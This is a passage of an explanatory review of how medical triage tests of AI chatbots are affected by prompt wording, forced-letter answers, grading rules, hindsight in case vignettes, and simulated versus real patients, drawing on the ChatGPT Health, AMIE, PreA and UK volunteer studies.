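| Failing to advise urgent help | Yes, in the first answer | Yes, including after a scripted objection | Yes, including after repeated reassurance from the user |
| Gathering facts but giving poor advice | No, because the facts are supplied | No, because the facts are supplied | Yes |
| Faults in the surrounding software | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if the tester uses the deployed system |

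## How much do wording, answer format and scoring change the result?

A vignette can show that an assistant fails to advise urgent help, but the failure rate depends on how the tester words the case, what form the answer must take and who grades it. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, involves all three. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot within days of its launch and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design gave a misleading picture of real use. According to Medical Economics, the company objected that people use the chatbot in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions.

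### Where the 51.6% comes from

Ramaswamy's team wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses.

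The prompt required a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence score. The letters stood for staying at home (A), seeing a doctor in the next few weeks (B), seeing one within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency room now (D). The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

Three doctors set the correct answers, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer, and they came from two scenarios: an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The chatbot responded to 16 variants of each of these four vignettes and answered C in 33 of the 64 responses.

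| Emergency vignette | Responses that under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The headline rate therefore mostly reflects one asthma attack. During peer review, the team also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it failed to do so in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both figures depend on which conditions the testers chose, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general.

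The results also depend on the doctors' answer key. For appendicitis, the doctors accepted either C or D, but for asthma, C counted as a failure. If they had accepted C for asthma too, the failure rate would have been 7.8% (5 of 64) instead of 51.6%.

#### The authors' defence

One reviewer asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to let the chatbot answer freely and to sort its answers into the four levels afterwards. They replied that they had used one template throughout and had not tested other wordings. They had asked for letter answers because these are reproducible and leave less to a grader's interpretation. They agreed that free answers might contain more hedged advice and added this to the paper's limitations.

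They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete and less orderly information than a vignette. This assumes that the chatbot can't ask for what is missing. Their data don't clearly support the argument for emergencies either. Under-triage was 56% with test results and 47% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

The confidence scores did little to make up for the forced letter answer, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also asked for a confidence rating with each letter, and the chatbots reported high confidence on all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

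### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the triage error came from the test itself. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they worked, so they tested other leading models.

In the first study, the researchers used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models averaged 63.6% under the original rules and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely. Because this comparison changed several things at once, the researchers then varied only the answer format in a single asthma case, with 25 runs for each combination.

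| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models recommended emergency care every time in their own words, but usually picked a less urgent letter. The letter was not the only cause, though. In a smaller set of runs that all required a letter, the same three models got the clinically worded version wrong 15 times out of 15 and a brief patient-style version right 15 times out of 15. (The background instructions to the model also differed.)

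The second study was a more faithful replication. The researchers tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, leaving out the other 15 variants of each. They also had a language model rewrite every vignette as an ordinary patient's message with the same facts. A doctor with emergency experience checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that altered the content or made the case sound more or less urgent. Similar checks would be useful for simulated users, which also paraphrase a case file.

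| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Natural wording did not simply help. Changing both the wording and the form of the answer lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and there are two ways to divide up that loss:

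$$\underbrace{+2.6}_{\text{wording}}\ \underbrace{-\ 5.7}_{\text{free text}} \;=\; -3.1 \;=\; \underbrace{-1.2}_{\text{free text}}\ \underbrace{-\ 1.9}_{\text{wording}}$$

On the left, the wording changes first, and on the right, the answer format does. The patient's wording raised accuracy when the models answered with a letter and lowered it when they answered in free text. Starting from the original prompt, changing only the wording added 2.6 points, and changing only the format to free text subtracted 1.2. A tester who summed these effects would expect both changes together to add 1.4 points, but accuracy fell. The 1.2-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance, but the 5.7-point difference between letters and free text on the patient's wording is large enough.

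Instructions to the assistant can affect the score more than the wording of the case. With a plain request for one letter, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 86.7% on the patient-worded cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.7%. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a passage asking the model to think like an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see it, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. The gap between the two models grew from 5 points to 23, which is hard to dismiss even though this was a single run with slightly different answer categories.

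### Grading advice that depends on the next message

Free text raised the under-triage rate on the four emergencies from 16.7% to 50.0% when the wording changed as well. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was graded C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", and the graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

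The indigestion case shows how much the available options matter. An assistant might tell the man to ring the urgent advice line today, and to call an ambulance if the pain doesn't go away with rest. That matches option (c) in the vignette exactly. If the only options had been a routine appointment or an ambulance, a grader would have had to call the same advice either too slow or too drastic.

Such conditional advice was common. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers to the patient-worded cases made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, often something the patient was supposed to check, and 37% asked a direct question. A single-message test ends before the patient can reply. This supports OpenAI's objection to the format, but doesn't show that the chatbot would eventually have given the right advice.

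#### Two graders, two failure rates

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the free-text answers. They disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to patient-worded cases, and the disagreements mattered most on the emergencies. In the originally worded ketoacidosis case without test results, one grader decided that only one of the six free-text answers sent the patient to the emergency department, while the other counted five. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to the first grader and 25% according to the second.

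A doctor who couldn't see the graders' labels then reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. In a second look at 15 contested answers, the doctor always agreed with at least one grader about what the model had recommended. But the doctor's own view of the right advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of them. Much of the apparent grading error was therefore disagreement about the correct answer. This review can't show how often the benchmark is wrong, because it relied on one doctor and a deliberately hard sample.

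The scoring rule can change the result even when the set of answers is fixed and people agree on how to read them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses per model to questions about breathing problems, first counting only exact matches with the reference and then also counting answers specified in advance as acceptable.

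| Model | Exact match | Exact or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 75.3% |

The lenient rule raised every model's score by 11 or 12 points and did not change their ranking. A difference of this size between two studies could come entirely from the scoring rule, though comparisons between models within either study would still be sound.

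### How much of the failure was the format?

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' conclusion that the 51.6% is not a stable finding across leading models is well supported, but their data also suggest that the format does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's results. On the asthma vignette with test results, their six models chose D in all 12 runs under the exact original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had chosen C. Its written explanations for this case also supported C, for instance by noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists the underlying model as a version of gpt-5-mini, so the difference may be due to the model's smaller size.

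The fair comparison for the replication's 16.7% is 25%, not 51.6%, because the replication used only one variant, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies. In that variant, ChatGPT Health also gave acceptable answers to 80.0% of the 60 vignettes, close to the other models' 81.8%.

Using one variant also hid some failures. In a separate check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 variants of each of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 16 times, about as often as ChatGPT Health (17). On the ketoacidosis case, Opus was right in all eight variants without reassurance from friends or family, but in only one of the eight that included this reassurance, which the replication had left out.

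#### A look inside smaller models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the same 60 vignettes to study three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* Answering in free text instead of by letter raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7%, but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, so the original lettering caused most of the gap between its scores in the two formats.

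The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from the models' internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on activity from when the models were processing the case, whichever answer format they had to use. The researchers infer that the format mainly affects the step from interpreting the case to producing an answer. The classifier did worse on activity from just before the answer began, and for Qwen it was no better than chance. But this decline was about as large before free-text answers as before letter answers, so it can't by itself explain why the results differed between formats.

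### Cases written after the diagnosis

A vignette can also be too easy because its author knew the answer. Many benchmarks take their cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they have a diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used records from an American hospital to measure the possible effect. For each of 1,053 emergency patients, they gave four language models different descriptions of the same case and had the models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

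| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| A reconstruction from the triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| A summary of the kind benchmarks use | 39.7% |
| The history in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diseases lowered all three scores but left the gaps between them unchanged. The later texts still contained words that hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. Benchmark designers often filter out cases that name the diagnosis, but this would not remove such clues.

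The gaps of 14 and 20 points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the reconstruction also lacked the account of the illness that a doctor would take on arrival. The database has no such notes. If the man with indigestion came to an emergency department, the triage record might list only "chest discomfort". A discharge summary that mentioned the stairs would make his case easier, but a doctor could have learned about them on arrival by asking.

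Benchmark designers have also worried that a simulator that knows the diagnosis will reveal it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with simulated laboratory results by training a classifier on real results and measuring how well it identified the diagnosis from simulated ones. Telling the simulator the diagnosis improved the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. This suggests that simulated laboratory results reveal little, but simulated patients like those in PatientSim also know their diagnosis and could still reveal it through their choice of words.

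The type of simulator mattered more than whether it was given the answer. Measured with the same kind of classifier, test results generated by general language models carried 16% to 32% of the diagnostic information in real results, compared with 72% for a model trained on hospital records. An assistant that orders a sensible test may therefore get less information from a simulated result than from a real one, and score lower for reasons unrelated to its questions.

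Hindsight could also make conversation seem to reduce accuracy more than it does, because no real patient may have offered some of the clues that an assistant misses. Zhu and colleagues did not test this directly, but they gave the three descriptions to six assistants that could order examinations. Compared with the reconstruction, the benchmark summary raised accuracy by an average of 7.2 points and the discharge history by 12.5. The assistants' ranking barely changed between the reconstruction and the summary, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, meaning that one of the 15 pairs of assistants switched order.

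### Separating the effects

To separate the effect of conversation from that of the answer format, a tester needs to present cases both as static descriptions and as conversations, and test each with both multiple-choice and free-text answers, as in CRAFT-MD, because the effect of one change may depend on the other. The same graders should score every free-text answer, and doctors should check a sample that includes the most urgent cases.

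Even this would not show whether the advice changed or only its score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their models produced a new response in each format, so a model may have given different advice when it had to choose a letter. One remedy would be to let the assistant answer freely and then, in the same conversation, ask which letter best fits the advice it just gave. If the grader chooses C and the assistant chooses D, they disagree about how to classify the same advice.

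Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose another experiment, which they consider the most important one missing from this research. The assistant could ask questions, and the patient's answers would come from a prewritten script instead of a language model. Comparing this with a single-message test would show what the assistant gains from being allowed to ask, without adding a simulated user's errors to the result.

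## What happens when the user is a real person?

A prewritten script leaves out the mistakes real people make. Researchers have tested medical assistants with actors playing patients, with volunteers who read about an illness and asked for advice as if they had it, and with real patients. The assistants did well with actors, and one small clinic study suggests they can do well with real patients. Volunteers who used a language model did no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

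These results conflict less than they seem to. The researchers mostly scored the assistant's diagnosis when the users were actors or patients, but scored the user's own conclusion when the users were volunteers. An assistant could therefore give a volunteer good advice and still fail if the volunteer didn't use it.

### Actors in a text chat

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's research system AMIE in a remote objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) with 149 cases from Canada, the UK and India. In each case, a trained actor playing the patient had separate text chats with AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialist doctors who graded the consultations knew which were with AMIE.

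AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the researchers counted only its first suggestion or its first three. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 24 of 26. (These figures come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2025.)

The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were not used to consulting by text chat and couldn't hear the patient's voice or see the patient wince. Tu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the study as representative of ordinary practice, even ordinary remote practice. In a later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE conducted several visits with each patient, and its management plans were at least about as good as the doctors'. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation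 capabilities*, announced a version that consults by live video, again in simulated settings.

AMIE had learned partly from simulated users, in practice conversations where it played the patient, the doctor and a critic that knew the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. Each round of training added 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. The simulated patients were told to answer honestly. AMIE also trained on exam questions and transcripts of real consultations, so its success with actors doesn't show how much the simulated patients contributed.

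### Psychiatrists playing patients

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated psychiatric patients, using another model to score each attempt. To isolate the effect of this training, they compared the trained version with the original under identical instructions.

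Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases, and both versions of the model interviewed the same psychiatrist in each case. The case files contained guarded facts, such as a hidden risk factor or how an earlier treatment had gone. Information gating relied on the psychiatrists' judgement instead of software rules. They decided turn by turn whether the model had built enough trust and asked a specific enough question to be told one of these facts. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which version had conducted the interview.

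The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 cases. Graders considered its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of encounters, compared with 33.3% for the original. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 46.7% of encounters, compared with 26.7% for the original. Practice with simulated patients therefore carried over to people. But no human clinicians conducted interviews for comparison, and the trained version's average score for clinical skills was only 3.04 out of 5, where 3 means satisfactory.

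The trained version also took a median of 60 turns per interview, while the original took 8. This difference could have helped the psychiatrists playing patients tell the versions apart. It is less likely to explain the graders' scores, because the improvement was not significantly larger in cases where interview lengths differed most.

#### The same 60 cases with simulated patients

Schmidgall and colleagues reran the 60 cases with the simulated patients from training, which makes it possible to see how a simulated user changes the result. They measured the trained version's advantage as

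$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference between the two versions' scores and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that difference from case to case.

| Who played the patient | Who graded | Advantage of the trained version ($d_z$) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |

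All three rows favour the trained version, but its advantage appears three times as large in the fully simulated test as in the psychiatrists' test. Replacing the grader accounts for 0.77 of the increase and replacing the patient for 0.63. Both changes helped the trained version, which had practised with this simulator and learned from the same grading model's scores. The first figure may also be a little low, since only one psychiatrist graded each transcript and differences between graders would have added to the variation between cases.

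The trained version took 16 turns with the simulated patients, about a quarter as many as with the psychiatrists. The original version took 8 turns with either. The simulated patients may have revealed their guarded facts too easily, although the two settings also used different chat interfaces.

The simulator was much worse at identifying the cases in which training had helped. When the language model graded both settings, the trained version's advantage with a simulated patient correlated at only 0.14 with its advantage in the same case with a psychiatrist. Against the psychiatrists' own grades, the correlation was 0.09. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't estimate how far apart they are. The claim about distance is well supported, but the claim about ranking rests on a single pair of models with a large difference between them, which is the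 easiest kind of ranking to get right.

Psychiatrists are also unusual patients. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatrists may present symptoms in textbook patterns. A psychiatrist who withholds a fact knows it matters and is waiting for the right question, but someone with no medical training may not know there is anything to mention.

### Volunteers seeking advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with members of the public, described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

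Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a cold, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. Each scenario also included details about the person's life and medical history that had nothing to do with the problem, so volunteers had to work out what was relevant. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The conditions answer counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on a list compiled by four other doctors. Most volunteers did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

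Bean and colleagues tested each model without the volunteers by giving it the full scenarios and the same two questions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a volunteer | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

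The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but volunteers using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The volunteers chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. When the volunteers were wrong, they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The control group did about as well as the model users at choosing a course of action and better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If about a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition on their own, but using them left people less likely to name one than searching the web would have.

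#### Where the information got lost

Between the models' performance alone and the volunteers' answers, there were two places to lose a correct condition. The model might never mention it, or the volunteer might not adopt it. Averaged over the three models, the steps were

$$94.9\% \;\xrightarrow{\;-26.3\;}\; 68.6\% \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{more than } -34.1\;}\; \text{under } 34.5\%$$

where the middle figure is the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had already mentioned one. If some volunteers thought of a relevant condition without the model's help, even more of the models' correct suggestions went to waste.

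Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong in the first step. In 16 of them, the volunteer's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the volunteer mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One volunteer with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The man with indigestion makes the same kind of omission when he leaves out the stairs.

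Volunteers also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which limited the model's likely answers. One volunteer deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions, which none of the simulated users described so far was built to do.

The models also made mistakes. Two of them responded only to a minor detail in the user's message, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, a model gave a person in the UK part of an American phone number to call, and then the Australian emergency number.

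The most worrying example involves a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Two volunteers wrote to GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice on nearly identical messages, but only the volunteer advised to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of this kind of bleed. The missing fact may explain part of the difference. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it began.

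In the second step, the volunteers had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. A model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in the volunteers' answers, 38.7% were on the list, so the volunteers were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the most conversations, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions per answer. So even in conversations with real people, counting a model's correct suggestions can give a misleading idea of how much it helps them.

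The 60-point gap between models and volunteers somewhat exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Volunteers listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a long list would have had more chances to match. Comparing their choices of a course of action is fairer because everyone had to pick exactly one option. On that measure, the gap was at least 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance.

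#### Would other tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the users' poor results. One was a static test of 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores had little relation to each other. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

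The lack of a relation is partly due to the design, because the exam questions describe different patients from the scenarios and some topics had very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed). The models' answers to the ten scenarios are a better static baseline, but they also greatly overestimated performance with real users.

The other test replaced the volunteers with simulated users. GPT-4o received a scenario, consulted one of the three models and then answered the two questions as the patient. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all.

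| | Model alone | Simulated user with the model | Volunteer with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The volunteers scored lower than the models, and the simulated users reproduced a little over half of that drop for identifying conditions but none of it for choosing a course of action. A tester who relied on simulated users would have concluded that talking to a user did not worsen the choice between waiting at home and going to hospital.

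The simulated users were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real volunteers with the same scenario and the same model made different choices. Running the simulation ten times therefore gave little more information than running it once.

Bean and colleagues tested whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios by fitting a line that predicted the volunteers' accuracy on each scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did 10 points better on a scenario, volunteers did too.

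| Model consulted | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For conditions, the simulated users' scores had essentially no relation to the volunteers' scores. The slopes for the course of action are harder to interpret, because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. Suppose that 30% of volunteers succeeded on every scenario where the simulated users always failed, and 60% on every scenario where the simulated users always succeeded. The simulation would have separated the harder scenarios from the easier ones perfectly, yet the slope would be only 0.3, about what the table shows for GPT-4o and Llama 3. The simulated users may have been somewhat better at telling hard scenarios from easy ones than the slopes suggest, but with ten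 scenarios per model, the margins of error are too wide to say how much better.

#### How far the result extends

The volunteers used these models between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. Improvement could come at either step of the loss. A model that asks better questions would recover some of the cases in which the volunteer left something out. The second step depends more on how the model presents its advice than on medical knowledge. A model might help more by naming the most likely condition and telling the user plainly where to go for care than by offering several possibilities. Newer models could also recommend the right course of action more often, since the 2024 models got it wrong nearly half the time even when given the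 full scenario.

The simulated user was GPT-4o with a simple, one-paragraph prompt to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use plain words, keep messages short and invent nothing. The prompt included no information gating or persona, and did not ask GPT-4o to forget, misunderstand or ignore anything. It also couldn't remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge, so the simulated patient could draw on knowledge the volunteers lacked when choosing among the assistant's suggestions. This probably matters more here than in most simulated tests, where the patient only answers questions and doesn't judge the advice. The result is strong evidence against this kind of simulator but weaker evidence against better ones. In ChatBench, for example, a simulator trained on real conversations came closer to people's results than an untrained one.

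A more serious objection is that the volunteers were only acting. They were paid £2.25 to read about an illness, and had no pain or fear to make them persist. The written scenario could make their task easier than a real patient's, because it had already put the symptoms into words. It could also make the task harder, because someone with real stomach pain can press on the sore spot when the assistant asks, while a volunteer can only look for the answer in the text. The 34.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients would succeed.

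The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups read the same scenarios, received the same payment, and were equally unafraid. Real illness could change that comparison only if it affected people using chatbots differently from people using search engines. It might, for instance if frightened people are more willing to answer a chatbot's questions than to read several web pages, but the experiment gives no reason to assume so.

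### Patients in a clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) gave AMIE to patients with real complaints at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication in October 2026.

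Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them kept their appointment.

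The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. The preprint records three occasions on which one of them made a remark to the patient, including a correction after AMIE placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of conversations with corrections or additions at up to six in the published version. No stops in 100 conversations is reassuring but leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none:

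$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.048$$

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. None of the participants went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed it. The study therefore had almost no chance of detecting under-triage, the failure that caused most concern in the tests of ChatGPT Health.

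#### How accurate were the diagnoses?

To establish the correct diagnoses, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's first suggestion matched their diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases and among its first seven in 88 (90%).

The 90% figure is easy to misread. A list of seven possibilities is useful to a doctor preparing for an appointment, but it might be of little use to a patient at home, given how badly the volunteers chose among two or three.

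The diagnoses in the records were not fully independent of AMIE either. The treating doctors had AMIE's transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses. Doctors reported having read it for 44 visits, and in 57% of those they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference was a doctor's judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE will look more accurate than it was. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in those confirmed by a test, but the difference was not significant, and unconfirmed cases may simply be easier.

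Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the treating doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only its chat with the patient, while the treating doctors had that chat, access to the medical records and their own examination of the patient.

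AMIE clearly outperformed doctors in the study with actors but not in the clinic. This difference can't be attributed to the actors alone, because the studies also differed in other ways. In the clinic, the doctors worked in their normal way instead of by text. The AMIE used there was also a different system, built on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a smaller model because the larger one responded too slowly. Separating these effects would require testing one version of AMIE on the same cases with actors, simulated users and patients.

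#### What the patients did that actors had not

Patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in the earlier studies, and the difference was most consistent for trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest. An actor has little reason to worry about confidentiality, because the medical history is invented. The doctors who graded the conversations also rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns more highly than the patients did. A simulated test in which a doctor or a language model judges these qualities may therefore rate them too highly.

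Two patients who started a chat turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their record. One problem concerned pregnancy and the other mental health, so both had to leave the study. A simulated user normally opens with the complaint in its case file and would not use one complaint to get an appointment about another unless the designer had thought of that.

Some patients also needed help with screen sharing and passwords, and older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list. The researchers had already excluded people without a laptop or desktop computer. The 98 patients accounted for only 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits in that period and tended to be younger than its usual patients. They also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

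#### What a comparison group would add

Every patient in the clinic study used AMIE, so we can't know how the appointments would have gone without it. In interviews, doctors said patients arrived better prepared and visits left more time for discussion. Doctors found AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read the transcript. But a paper questionnaire or a nurse's phone call might have helped as much. The headline claim that AI could improve relationships between patients and doctors is a reasonable hypothesis, but this study was not designed to test it.

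A much larger trial in China did have a comparison group. According to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, researchers randomised 2,138 people at two centres and analysed data from 2,069. Some used a chatbot called PreA, which took a history and sent the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, versus 4.41 minutes without it. Patients and the people accompanying them also found communication with the doctor easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

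The trial assigned people at random, so it is good evidence that PreA shortened consultations. Patients did not save time, though, because they first spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. Reports in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex, and specialists would probably have found almost any written history more helpful than that. A stronger comparison would give the other group a standard questionnaire, so that the two groups differed in whether the questions adapted to the patient's answers. To find out whether the chatbot's questions lead to better care, researchers would have to follow both groups until they knew what had been wrong with each patient.

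## How can a simulated user itself be tested?

Studies with real patients take months, so most testers will keep using simulated users and need a way to check them. They can check whether the simulator follows its instructions, as trainers check an actor against the script. They can also check whether it behaves like people, and whether an assistant gets the same results with it as with people. A simulator can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

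### A customer-service test

Much of the evidence comes from a test introduced in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The assistant, usually called an agent because it acts as well as talks, works for an online shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and software tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, using an instruction hidden from the agent, and can't see the agent's tool use.

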